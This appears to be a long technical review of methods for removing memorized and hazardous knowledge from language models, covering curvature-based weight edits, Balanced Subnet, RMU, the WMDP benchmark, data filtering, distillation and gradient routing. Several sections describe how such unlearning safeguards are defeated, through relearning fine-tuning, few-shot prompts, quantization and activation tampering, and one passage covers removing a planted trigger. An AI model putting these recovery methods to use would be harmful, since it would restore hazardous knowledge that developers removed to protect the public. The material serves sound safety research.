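The main baseline in these experiments was Balanced Subnet, a method from *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* that learns which weights to delete by training an on-off switch for each one. Gradient descent can't adjust an on-off switch in small steps, so the method adjusts a continuous score that sets each switch.

An earlier version, Subnet, searched only for the weights that recitation depends on. Balanced Subnet adds a penalty for choosing weights that are important for other text. One test used a small model that continued number sequences and had also learned to repeat one fixed token after a trigger. Both versions almost eliminated this repetition, but Subnet lowered accuracy on normal sequences from 97.0% to 61.6%, while Balanced Subnet kept it at 96.8%.

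The same experiments included Second Order Unlearning, a curvature-based method that uses an approximate Hessian to find and delete the weights most critical to memorized sequences. It left 49% of the trigger responses in place and lowered accuracy to 76.1%. In a small language model, it reduced recitation of planted noise from 13.1% to 1.3%, but a planted trigger still worked every time. Balanced Subnet reduced both to zero, although removing the trigger raised perplexity from 63.2 to 71.9. Second Order Unlearning ranks weights by their importance to the memorized text but doesn't measure their importance to everything else. That may be why it did badly, since Subnet without the balancing penalty had a similar problem.

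Ordinary training also worked well. When the small language model trained further on data without the planted noise, it stopped reproducing the noise and its perplexity improved from 56.9 to 51.7, but this took about 40 times as long as Balanced Subnet.

### Recitation after the edit

Merullo and colleagues collected 1,000 passages that OLMo-2 7B recites exactly from its training data, after removing near-duplicates. They used half to train Balanced Subnet and to choose settings for their own edit, and the other half for testing. (Goodfire's explainer says both methods were trained on the test passages, but the study's appendix describes a separate half.) They also tested whether the model could supply the last eight tokens of 512 historical quotations that had not been used for either method.

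The best settings changed the gate and up matrices in layers 23 to 25 of the model's 32 and kept 60% of the curvature in each matrix. A third method, singular value decomposition (SVD), uses no data. It writes W as a sum of simple matrices and deletes the smallest ones. The table shows recitation as a percentage. An answer counts as near-exact if it needs at most one edit for every four tokens, which allows two edits for a quotation.

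| Model | Edit | Training passages, exact | Quotations, exact | Quotations, near-exact | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 19.04 |
| | Balanced Subnet | 6.0 | 60.0 | 79.0 | 23.59 |
| | SVD | 3.0 | 17.5 | 30.4 | 22.49 |
| | K-FAC | 3.4 | 16.1 | 23.8 | 22.84 |
| 1B | None | 98.5 | 98.5 | 99.0 | 23.19 |
| | Balanced Subnet | 3.0 | 57.0 | 66.0 | 25.41 |
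| | SVD | 3.2 | 39.6 | 48.5 | 26.94 |
| | K-FAC | 2.8 | 27.7 | 39.9 | 26.53 |

All three edits nearly eliminated exact recitation of the training passages, but their effects on the quotations differed. Balanced Subnet left most of the quotations intact. Its sample outputs suggest that it had learned to recognize a certain kind of text. After this edit, the 7B model mostly repeats the word "measure" on memorized web pages but continues the opening of Harry Potter as before. The training passages include a lot of web boilerplate, such as lists of HTML tags, and historical quotations don't look much like that.

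After the K-FAC edit, the model usually writes fluent text that departs from the memorized text, but it still continues the preamble to the US Constitution correctly. A text that appears very often in the training data may depend on directions with enough curvature to survive the edit.

The SVD results are harder to reconcile with the curvature account. On the 7B model, SVD and K-FAC differed by two of the 500 training passages and about seven of the 512 quotations, and SVD raised perplexity slightly less. K-FAC was better at preventing near-exact recitation of the quotations but slightly worse on the training passages. It also had a clear advantage on quotations in the 1B model. Curvature therefore seems to help with passages outside the tuning data, but in the 7B model SVD achieved most of the same suppression by changing a single layer, without using any data.

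Merullo and colleagues suggest that the two methods may often delete similar things, because a trained weight matrix responds most strongly to common inputs. They did not test this directly. The curvature basis separated memorized from ordinary text much more consistently than SVD did in their measurements of activations. This gave the 7B edit only a small advantage, which fits the earlier finding that the best place to edit a fact is not necessarily where the model stores it.

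Some of the suppression may also be a side effect of general damage. To recite a passage exactly, the model has to get 48 tokens right in a row. If an edit gave each token an independent 7% chance of being wrong, the model would still recite only about 3% of passages. The K-FAC edit does enough damage for this to be a concern, since it raised perplexity from 19.04 to 22.84, or average loss per token by 0.18. A useful control would delete random directions until perplexity reached the same level and then count the passages the model still recites. Random damage would probably suppress much less recitation for the same rise in perplexity, judging by the experiment that removed random attention heads from GPT-2-XL.

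### Shifted prompts and repeated attempts

A model that fails to recite a passage from one prompt may succeed from another. Huang and colleagues found that some unlearned models recited more when the prompt's position in the passage changed. Merullo and colleagues repeated this test on edited versions of OLMo-2. When the position changed, the average number of tokens recited correctly rose from 6.6 to 13.3 for the model edited with K-FAC, from 6.3 to 12.8 for SVD, and from 4.6 to 9.8 for Balanced Subnet.

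In the earlier tests, it rose from 19 to 35 tokens after gradient ascent and from 23 to 36 after sparse fine-tuning. Merullo and colleagues conclude that the newer edits are more robust because the increases are smaller and the totals are lower. But the K-FAC figure doubled, a larger relative increase than the 84% and 57% in the earlier tests. The shift still recovered a good deal of text that the standard test had missed.

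They also looked only at each model's single most probable continuation, whereas an attacker can ask for many. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder test, which counts a passage as recovered if any of 21 outputs comes close to it. Some outputs come from random sampling and others from beam search, which follows several promising continuations at once. Of 634 passages that the earlier model OLMo-7B reproduces, 24.5% were still recoverable after the paper's own edit and 32.0% after the most similar earlier method. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for the K-FAC edit, but they suggest that testing one output per passage can make suppression look more complete than it is.

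The edit by Hakimi and colleagues also divides the work differently. It starts from a known passage, picks a word in it, and finds a few neurons in the MLP blocks that affect the model's score for that word. It then changes the vector that each neuron adds to the model's internal state. Let V be a matrix with one column for each word or word piece in the vocabulary, and let t be the column for the chosen word. To change that word's score by δ while disturbing the other scores as little as possible, the least-squares solution is

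change to the neuron's vector = δ(VVᵀ)⁻¹t

Up to a constant, VVᵀ is the curvature of the squared error in the scores. The edit uses this curvature to limit side effects and uses the passage to set the target. Hakimi and colleagues claim only that the edit suppresses the passage when the model is given a particular prompt, not that it removes the underlying information.

### Wrong labels and memorized rules

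The image results are better evidence that low-curvature directions store memorized content in particular. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer, an image classifier with a design similar to a language model's, on ImageNet with 10% of the labels randomized. They then edited the MLP blocks in the first and last layers, keeping 75% of the curvature. The table gives accuracy in percent.

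| Edit | Gives the memorized wrong label | Gives the true label for those images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 | 10.5 | 67.0 |
| SVD | 3.5 | 58.9 | 67.8 |
| K-FAC | 3.5 | 66.5 | 71.7 |

The edit seems to have removed something that was interfering with a more general ability to recognize objects. General damage can't easily explain the results, since it would not raise accuracy on new images or bring back the true labels. A classifier trained without any wrong labels reached 77.2%, so the edit recovered part of the accuracy lost to the wrong labels.

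The separation between memorized and ordinary images was sharper in networks trained with stronger weight decay, with a large jump at around 0.3, the value used in the main experiment. A developer can't assume that the separation will be as sharp in a model trained differently.

Bernstein and colleagues found a similar effect with memorized rules. They trained small transformers on prompts that listed inputs and outputs of a hidden linear rule drawn from a fixed set. At first the models learned to work out unfamiliar rules from the examples in the prompt. With more training they memorized the fixed set and got worse at new rules. Keeping only the sharpest directions in the second MLP block made the models worse on memorized rules but much better on new ones, closing about half the gap to their best performance earlier in training. The same edit to the attention layer in that block made the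 models worse on both.

These rules are a closer analogy for hazardous knowledge than random labels are, because the models had to learn each rule from many examples. But in both experiments the network also had a general ability that produced the right answer once the memorized content was removed. If an edit removes a model's knowledge of which enzyme a protocol uses, the model has no general ability that can supply the answer.

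### What else the language model lost

The edited OLMo-2 7B kept 95% to 106% of its original accuracy on logical reasoning tasks and 93% to 99% on questions that came with a source text. It kept 74% to 86% on questions that required recalling facts and 66% to 74% on mathematics. Merullo and colleagues present this as a spectrum from reasoning to memorization, with recitation, at 3% to 16%, at the memorization end.

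Perplexity is a poor measure of such losses. Balanced Subnet raised perplexity slightly more than the edit did, yet it harmed factual recall and arithmetic far less. The scores below are percentages.

| Test | Original | Balanced Subnet | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, facts from memory | 80.7 | 77.9 | 59.8 |
| TriviaQA, facts from memory | 78.0 | 76.6 | 64.8 |
| TriviaQA with a source text | 76.0 | 70.8 | 72.0 |
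| GSM8K, mathematical word problems | 67.5 | 61.0 | 44.7 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2 | 27.2 | 11.6 |
| Object counting | 62.4 | 45.6 | 39.6 |
| Sports understanding | 84.0 | 66.4 | 83.2 |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 75.6 | 81.2 |

On ordinary text, Balanced Subnet also preserved the original model's ranking of the ten most likely next tokens better than the K-FAC edit did, scoring 0.97 out of 1 compared with 0.91.

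The edited model can make arithmetic errors even when its reasoning is correct. In one word problem, it correctly worked out that three cities have 20, 80 and 160 sheep, in the same words as the original model, but then added them up to 220 instead of 260. Scores on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, a difficult set of exam questions, fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while scores on the computer science questions stayed at about 26%.

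Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have memorized many small sums, or it may calculate them with precise machinery that it rarely uses for other text. Either would produce low average curvature. The difference affects how to interpret the edit, because under the second explanation a flat direction can hold a real skill.

The results are stronger evidence that logical reasoning survived the edit than that the edit improved it. The gain on Boolean expressions was 12 questions out of 250. In Merullo and colleagues' example of improved reasoning, the edited model groups the expression wrongly and evaluates one part of it wrongly, but still gets the right answer because the last step is "and False".

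The edit reduced recall of rare facts more than of common ones. Merullo and colleagues tested 26 kinds of factual relation, ordered by how often they appear in training data. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by at most a few points. Accuracy on the rarest, such as a company's chief executive, fell by as much as 78% relative to the original model. The ordering is approximate because it comes from an earlier OLMo model with different training data, but the pattern is what we would expect from dilution.

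They could also anticipate which tasks the edit would harm. In the three edited layers, memorized text produced activations along the flattest directions about 1.6 times as strong as those from OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and the edit barely changed the model's OpenBookQA score. Simple arithmetic produced activations much closer in strength to those from memorized text, and accuracy on it dropped sharply. A developer could take the same measurement before making the edit.

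### Curvature or saliency

The ranking uses λᵢμⱼ and takes no account of how much of W lies along each pair. The saliency of a pair, the estimated rise in average loss when its coefficient goes to zero, includes both:

saliency = ½λᵢμⱼCᵢⱼ²

The extra factor can reverse the order. The table uses the eigenvalues from the 2×2 example with a different set of coefficients.

| Pair | Curvature | Coefficient | Saliency |
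|---|---|---|---|
| u₁, v₁ | 8 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| u₁, v₂ | 0.2 | 3 | 0.9 |
| u₂, v₁ | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| u₂, v₂ | 0.005 | 20 | 1.0 |

Keeping only the pair with the highest curvature raises the loss by an estimated 2.0, compared with 1.04 for keeping only the pair with the highest saliency. Ranking by saliency is therefore better for making a model smaller.

Suppressing memorized text is a different problem, because the edit should hurt that text as much as possible for a given amount of harm to everything else. If memorized passages have curvature t along a pair, deleting it raises their loss by about ½tCᵢⱼ². Dividing by the saliency gives

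harm to memorized text / harm to average text = t / (λᵢμⱼ)

The coefficient cancels, as weight size does in selective synaptic dampening. Suppose t is 0.1 for every pair. Deleting the flattest pair then raises the loss on memorized text 20 times as much as on average text, while deleting the sharpest pair raises it only one-eightieth as much as on average text. Ranking by saliency would protect the flattest pair because of its large coefficient, even though it is the best one to delete. If memorized content uses all directions about equally, ranking by λᵢμⱼ gives the right order for this purpose. If it uses some directions much more than others, neither ranking has enough information to determine which pairs to delete.

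Saliency could still help a developer decide when to stop deleting. Keeping the same share of curvature can do different amounts of damage. The estimated damage from keeping 60% is 2.0 here, but it was 1.3 with the coefficients in the first example. A developer could delete pairs in order of curvature until their total saliency reached a chosen limit. The limit would represent the same estimated damage in every layer, whereas Merullo and colleagues had to search over layers and thresholds. EK-FAC's corrected eigenvalues might improve both the order and the limit.

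*EigenDamage* (Wang, Grosse and colleagues, 2019) had already used saliency in the same basis to make image classifiers smaller. Its method adds up the saliencies of all the pairs that share an eigenvector, deletes the eigenvectors with the lowest totals, and retrains the network. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, pruning half of one network this way lowered its accuracy from 61.6% to 58.2%. The best comparable method that removed parts of the original weight matrices lowered it to 53.8%. Both methods estimate the rise in loss and differ mainly in what they delete, so the comparison supports the choice of basis, but it does not test whether flat directions store memorized content.

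Wang and colleagues also warn that the estimate becomes unreliable when too much is removed at once, so one version of their method prunes in several rounds and remeasures curvature each time. Merullo and colleagues make all their deletions in one step. Bernstein and colleagues find it surprising that this works, since curvature describes the loss only near the trained weights. They suggest that networks may have many directions in which a large change to the weights makes only a small change to the outputs, but leave the question open.

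### Would the edit remove hazardous knowledge?

Merullo and colleagues did not test the edit on hazardous knowledge. Their closest results, from MMLU-Pro, are inconclusive. After the edit, scores fell from 47.8% to 45.3% on biology, from 34.5% to 30.1% on health and from 16.3% to 12.0% on chemistry. The chemistry score was already near chance, and the loss of arithmetic could explain some of the drop. The score on computer science, the subject closest to cybersecurity, did not change.

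The edit would leave nearly all dangerous biology knowledge in place if that knowledge behaved like exam biology, but might remove most of it if it behaved like the names of chief executives. Real hazardous knowledge probably includes both laboratory methods that appear in thousands of papers and details that appear in only a few, such as an obscure reagent. The edit would be most likely to remove the reagent, along with other rare facts, including those about medicines and local history. No threshold can separate the reagent from harmless facts that are equally rare.

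Measuring how strongly WMDP questions activate the flat directions would be an easy first check. Strong activation would show only that the edit might reduce the model's score on those questions. Showing that the edit can affect those questions selectively would also require finding that they activate the flat directions more strongly than harmless questions of similar rarity do.

Another reason for doubt is that Bernstein and colleagues expect that memorization may take a different form when the content is "semantic, compositional or distributed across examples". Much hazardous knowledge fits that description better than random labels do. They also warn that the separation between layers could change in larger networks.

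The abilities that survive the edit are also a problem for safety. The edited model answered questions about a text in its prompt almost as well as before. Someone who already has a dangerous paper could give it to the model and ask for an explanation, so removing the model's memory of the paper would offer little protection. Goodfire sees a model that keeps its reasoning and loses some of its memory as an attractive goal, but as a safety measure, the edit would help mainly against people who can't find the missing facts elsewhere.

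The edit still requires some labeled data. The curvature measurement needs only ordinary text, but Merullo and colleagues used known memorized passages to decide which layers to change and how much to delete. They hope future work can avoid this step. To tune the edit for hazardous knowledge, a developer would presumably need a set of hazardous questions or documents. The developer could also use that set to target the hazardous knowledge directly, by comparing curvature on it with curvature on ordinary text or by training a mask on it.

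Goodfire calls the method "not yet mature" and its edits sometimes "heavy-handed", and suggests retraining the model afterwards to restore useful abilities such as arithmetic. That retraining might undo part of the edit. Merullo and colleagues expect suppressed memories to resurface with further training, and arithmetic depends on some of the same flat directions as recited text.

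## Testing whether hazardous knowledge has been removed

Merullo and colleagues measured whether a model could still recite particular passages, but researchers who try to remove hazardous knowledge usually measure their success with the WMDP benchmark. Many methods can bring a model's WMDP score close to chance. Showing that the knowledge has been removed from the weights is much harder, and most of the methods researchers have tested for this have failed.

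### The WMDP benchmark

Li and colleagues created WMDP with academics and technical consultants from the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI, SecureBio, MIT and other organizations, at a cost of more than $200,000. The version described in their paper has 4,157 questions: 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. The public release has 3,668, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026). Each question has four answer choices, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

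A public list of dangerous questions would help an attacker. The benchmark's questions therefore cover knowledge that leads up to dangerous information, lies close to it or is one component of it. At least two experts from different organizations checked every question. They judged 122 of the biology questions too sensitive to publish, and Li and colleagues kept these as a private test. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, before and after unlearning, so the public questions seem to be a reasonable stand-in for more sensitive ones in the same format.

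The benchmark comes with texts for unlearning. The biology forget set contains research papers that the question writers drew on, and the cybersecurity forget set contains passages from GitHub. The retain set is WikiText, which is made up of Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues also collected harmless texts on biology and cybersecurity, but their method worked better when the retain set looked quite different from the forget set, since training on similar text can teach the model the same things again. As a result, the method has little information for separating hazardous biology from ordinary biology. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure whether the benefit would outweigh the damage.

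### RMU

Li and colleagues published an unlearning method with the benchmark, now known as Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It fine-tunes a model to scramble its internal activations on hazardous text. Let h(t) be the edited model's activations at one chosen layer when it reads token t, and h₀(t) the original model's activations at the same point. RMU minimizes

average over hazardous text of ‖h(t) − cu‖² + α × average over ordinary text of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

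Here u is a fixed random direction, c sets how far to push the activations, and α sets how strongly to protect ordinary text. After the edit, hazardous text produces activations at that layer that the later layers have never processed, so the model answers poorly. An earlier version, CUT, instead pushed activations along the difference between those produced by two prompts, one telling the model that it was a novice in the subject and the other that it was an expert.

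CUT changed only three layers. On Yi-34B, a chat model with 34 billion weights, it lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 30.9% on the biology questions and from 45.8% to 29.2% on the cybersecurity questions. Accuracy on MMLU fell less, from 72.9% to 69.0%.

RMU gets its target from the hazardous text, and its second term penalizes weight changes in proportion to the curvature on ordinary text (the retain set). RMU never computes a Hessian, but for a small weight change δ, this term is approximately δᵀJᵀJδ, where J holds the derivatives of the layer's activations with respect to the weights. JᵀJ is the Gauss-Newton Hessian for a squared error in those activations.

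### What a low score can mean

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a high WMDP score isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. They also argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help. Later evidence has weakened both claims.

A high score may not even show that a model knows the facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. They made two harder versions of the test. One keeps only the 868 questions that three other models could not answer from the options alone. The other has 1,076 questions and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without showing the options together. They also point out that the benchmark tests factual knowledge, while biological risk may depend on other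 abilities, such as interpreting images and using software tools.

The 46% figure also affects how to interpret low scores. A model with no knowledge of the subject but good test-taking skills would score well above 25%. A score of exactly 25% after unlearning therefore suggests that the edit has disrupted the model's ability to process the question.

Newer models have more hazardous knowledge to remove. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent open models, which scored 79% to 83% on biology and 51% to 59% on cybersecurity before any unlearning. The biology scores are too close to the top of the test for us to learn much from them about how the models differ in what they could help someone do.

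The main problem with a low score is that the knowledge may be suppressed rather than removed. For example, an edit might add the same large vector to a model's activations for every question about viruses. The model might then fail all 1,000 questions on a test, but subtracting the vector would restore every answer. A model can learn this one correction from much less data than it would need to learn 1,000 facts.

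Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge in two ways. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from a model's activations, and these did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for prompts that would make the model answer. It succeeded within 50 steps on the original Yi-34B but had still failed after 2,500 steps on the unlearned one. They took these results as evidence that the edit did more than superficially hide the knowledge. But a probe can find only what reaches the activations, and the method works by scrambling them. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, note that people have since extracted answers from RMU models with prompts written by hand.

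### Retraining on some facts and testing others

The simplest relearning attack trains an edited model on the forget set and tests it on the same material. If the score rises, the training may have uncovered hidden knowledge, or it may just have taught the model the facts again. Deeb and Roger designed a test that separates the two:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that nobody could work out from one another.
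2. Divide them at random into two sets, T and V.
3. Unlearn both sets.
4. Retrain the unlearned model on T.
5. Test it on V.

For example, learning the year the World Health Organization was founded doesn't help anyone guess the year of an unrelated earthquake. So if retraining a model on the first fact restores its recall of the second, the second must still have been in the weights.

The test follows from a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether the WHO dates from 1948 or 1949. Let θ be the trained weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the fact completely if

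I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the WHO had been founded in the other year and the training data had said so, the weights after unlearning would not differ in any predictable way. Nobody can compute this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger use accuracy on V as an estimate. High accuracy shows that the information was still there. Low accuracy is weaker evidence, because a better attack might have found it.

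They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, and four sets of facts: dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions, WMDP questions with the overlapping ones taken out, and invented birthdays that they first taught to the model. In each run, T had 628 facts and V had 157. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so that hiding one format would not be enough. The three unlearning methods were RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. For the main results, they used only settings that cost at most 5% of the model's accuracy on retained material. They report

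recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining)

For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with every method.

The ratio somewhat overstates recovery because it doesn't subtract the score expected from guessing. If the original model scored 70% and the unlearned one 62%, the recovery rate would be 89%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing gives 37 of 45 points, or 82%. Without that correction, a model that only guessed would have a recovery rate of 36%. The corrected rate still indicates that most of the knowledge had survived.

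Splitting the facts into T and V works only if training on T doesn't teach the model the facts in V. Deeb and Roger checked this for the birthdays by training a model that had never seen any of them on T. Its best score on V was 31.2%, close to chance. WMDP questions are harder to separate completely because they share concepts, so some of the recovery on WMDP may have been new learning.

After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, less than 35% of accuracy on the birthdays came back, although RMU's recovery rate was still high. Facts learned in a short round of fine-tuning may be easier to remove than those learned in pretraining. Benchmarks like ToFU, which insert facts before removing them, could therefore make a method look more robust than it would be on real hazardous knowledge.

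Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on retained material had fallen to 25%, but retraining still recovered many of the event dates. They also built a harder case, in which a model hid some people's birthdays but kept answering questions about others. Unlearning reduced accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 98% to 35%, but retraining on T quickly raised it to 83%.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on Llama 3.1 8B in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. RMU lowered cybersecurity accuracy from 57.6% to 28.7%, and retraining on T raised it to 54.6%. Biology accuracy fell from 64.0% to 26.7%, then rose to 49.8%. After retraining, the model's margin above the 25% baseline was 91% of its original size for cybersecurity and 64% for biology. Retraining recovered less when Xiao and colleagues combined their own method, MCU, with an earlier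 one called CIR. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) also report better resistance to relearning in *RepSelect*.

A method could still pass this test without removing anything. If it hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on T would recover only the facts in T. The test also doesn't suit skills such as programming, because nobody can divide a skill into independent pieces. Much of the danger in a model's knowledge of cybersecurity may come from such skills.

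### Other ways the knowledge comes back

Fine-tuning can restore unlearned knowledge even without hazardous training text. Jin, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on 250 million tokens of general instructions, after removing the life-science material. In one model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, RMU had lowered biology accuracy from 83.2% to 44.1%, and the fine-tuning raised it to 78.3%. Cybersecurity accuracy, originally 57.6%, recovered less, from 27.5% to 40.6%. A company that adapted such a model for customer service could accidentally restore much of its hazardous knowledge.

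O'Brien and colleagues found the same weakness in circuit breaking, which fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid. Circuit breaking is similar to RMU and pushes activations on harmful text until they are at right angles to the original ones.

A few-shot prompt, which shows the model several solved examples before the question, can also bring content back without changing any weights. Sondej and colleagues report that a handful of examples can reverse the usual unlearning methods. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, circuit breaking held up better against this attack, so resistance to prompts doesn't imply resistance to training, or vice versa.

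Quantization, which rounds weights to a lower precision to save memory, could also undo some of the unlearning. If unlearning changed a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, rounding to the nearest tenth would erase the change because both values become 0.5. An edit made of many small changes could lose much of its effect this way, so Sondej and colleagues include quantization in their tests.

Tests that tamper with activations can find knowledge that prompts miss, but their results can also be misleading. O'Brien and colleagues searched for changes to a model's activations that made it answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied the same changes to other questions. This worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions, even in models trained without most of the subject. It failed when the model could not compare the options. The researchers suspect that the changes helped the model use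 general tricks for multiple-choice tests, so a recovered score, like an original score, can overstate what a model knows.

### Comparing with a model that never learned

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured in *Beyond Data Filtering* how much faster an unlearned model relearns than one that never had the knowledge. They trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, with and without the biology articles, then counted how many tokens of biology text each one needed to match the model trained on everything. The models trained without biology articles needed 85 million tokens, or 92 million if the training data had also left out medicine, chemistry and earth science. A model that had learned biology and then unlearned it with RMU needed only 13 million, so most of what it had learned still helped it relearn.

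An unlearned model can behave almost exactly like one that never learned the material and still relearn it much faster. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this under ideal conditions in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a small language model on English and Korean, and a second one, the oracle, on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's output probabilities on both languages until the KL divergence between the two was close to zero, so that it behaved as if it had never seen Korean. When they trained both models on Korean text, the bilingual model learned much faster than the oracle. The same thing happened in models that had to forget multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

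A third model started from random weights and was trained to copy the same oracle. It learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle, although its outputs were nearly the same as the bilingual model's. The two models differed in their weights, where the bilingual model still held traces of Korean that no longer appeared in its outputs.

This result is a problem for unlearning methods based on curvature. The Fisher matrix estimates how much a weight change alters a model's outputs, but two models with the same outputs can relearn at different speeds. An edit could therefore preserve the outputs on ordinary text and remove every sign of the knowledge from the outputs on hazardous text, yet leave that knowledge easy to recover. An objective defined only on outputs can't rule this out, so researchers have to test for it by retraining the model.

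### Filtering the training data

The most direct way to get a model that never learned hazardous content is to remove that content before training. O'Brien and colleagues did this with models of 6.9 billion weights, each trained on 550 billion tokens. They used a list of keywords to flag documents that might concern biological threats. Their stronger filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of pretraining documents. A second version kept flagged documents in the last stage of training if a classifier judged them harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

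The filtered models scored at chance on the version of WMDP that doesn't show the options together, with no measurable loss on unrelated subjects. They resisted relearning through 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of threat-related biology papers, whereas earlier safeguards, added after training, had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning the filtered models on Wikipedia articles didn't raise their scores.

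Those numbers are large for a relearning test but not for a determined attacker. The longest attack took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that good training data would be harder to get than computing power, since experts would have to collect and check it. They did not test how much data an attacker would need or how good it would have to be.

Filtering also fails when the prompt supplies the information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. The filtered models answered well, because they could still read and reason. Adding circuit breaking made them fail these questions, but fine-tuning combined with supplied text defeated every defence in the study.

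The largest practical limit of filtering is that it requires training a new model, so it can't fix an existing one, and every mistake in the filter is expensive to correct. Shilov and colleagues point out that when the classifier caught 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of those it flagged were hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues also used models much weaker than the leading ones. They trained the unfiltered model only until it reached about 50% on WMDP's biology questions, so a stronger model might learn more from the few hazardous documents the filter misses.

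### Distillation into a new model

In the experiment with the oracle, the random starting point made the student hard to retrain. A developer normally has no oracle but can use an unlearned model as the teacher. Lee and colleagues suppressed the unwanted ability with an ordinary unlearning method, then trained a new model from random weights to copy the unlearned one. The student learned the abilities that the teacher still showed and mostly did not learn the suppressed ones. In several cases it resisted relearning almost as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. The results were worse when the teacher was poor. In the arithmetic experiment, for example, the teacher made with RMU could solve only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems and still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems.

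Training a student from scratch costs nearly as much as training a new model. Lee and colleagues therefore tried a cheaper method called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by copying the undamaged version:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains a small amount of noise. More damage makes relearning slower but takes longer to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as perfect filtering did, while using 60% to 80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, while filtering needs labels for all of it.

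Like Fisher scrubbing, UNDO adds noise to the weights, but it spreads the damage evenly and includes a repair step. Lee and colleagues found that the amount of shrinking applied to the weights mattered more than the amount of noise, and that shrinking alone could be enough. They did not try damaging weights more where curvature on the retain set is low. That might preserve more of the model and reduce the compute needed for repair, but it might also leave the hidden knowledge intact if the model uses the same weights for ordinary text.

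The results were less impressive on WMDP. Applying UNDO to Gemma-2-2B made biology and cybersecurity knowledge harder to relearn under seven attacks, but it lowered the model's MMLU score by an average of 4.88%. Other methods offered a similar tradeoff. Lee and colleagues blame the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original training. A company with the original data and more computing power could test this explanation.

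### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Another approach is to choose in advance where a model will store the unwanted knowledge. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) do this in *Gradient Routing* by controlling which weights each training example can change. In one experiment, they added neurons to a small model trained on children's stories. Stories about forests and trees mainly changed the added neurons, while other stories could change the whole network. After training, they deleted the added neurons and briefly trained the remaining network on the other stories to repair the damage.

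Routing may work even when only some of the relevant examples are labeled. When Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one component of a model's activations, related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" ended up there too, an effect they call absorption. This gives routing an advantage over filtering, where a model can still learn from hazardous documents that the filter misses.

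Shilov and colleagues refined the method and tested it on biology. In each block of their Wikipedia model, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons. Training on biology articles could change only these weights. They switched the reserved weights off while training on a tenth of the other articles, so that the model learned to work without them. They trained the whole network normally on the remaining articles. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

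The resulting model needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology, the same as the model with the stricter data filter and seven times as many as a model treated with RMU. Training it to a given level of general knowledge took about 5% to 6% more compute than ordinary training. In a separate test with Spanish and English stories, 144 million tokens of unlabeled Spanish taught the rest of the network only about as much as 965,000 tokens would in ordinary training.

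These models were too small for a meaningful score on WMDP, so Shilov and colleagues measured loss on biology articles instead. They expect their method, like filtering, to be vulnerable when someone supplies the information in the prompt. Both methods also have to be part of the original training.

REX, the method in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, applies the idea to models that have finished pretraining. It works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many MLP blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. REX adds eight experts to every layer, initialized as copies of the existing experts that the model uses more for hazardous text than for ordinary text. It then trains the new experts on hazardous text and the old ones on ordinary text, deletes the new experts, and runs a light version of RMU on the remaining model.

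The table shows biology accuracy in percent, before and after the 250 million tokens of harmless fine-tuning.

| Model | Original | RMU, before | RMU, after | REX, before | REX, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2 | 44.1 | 78.3 | 32.4 | 42.8 |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 37.4 | 82.0 | 29.6 | 55.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9 | 29.2 | 60.8 | 33.6 | 41.3 |

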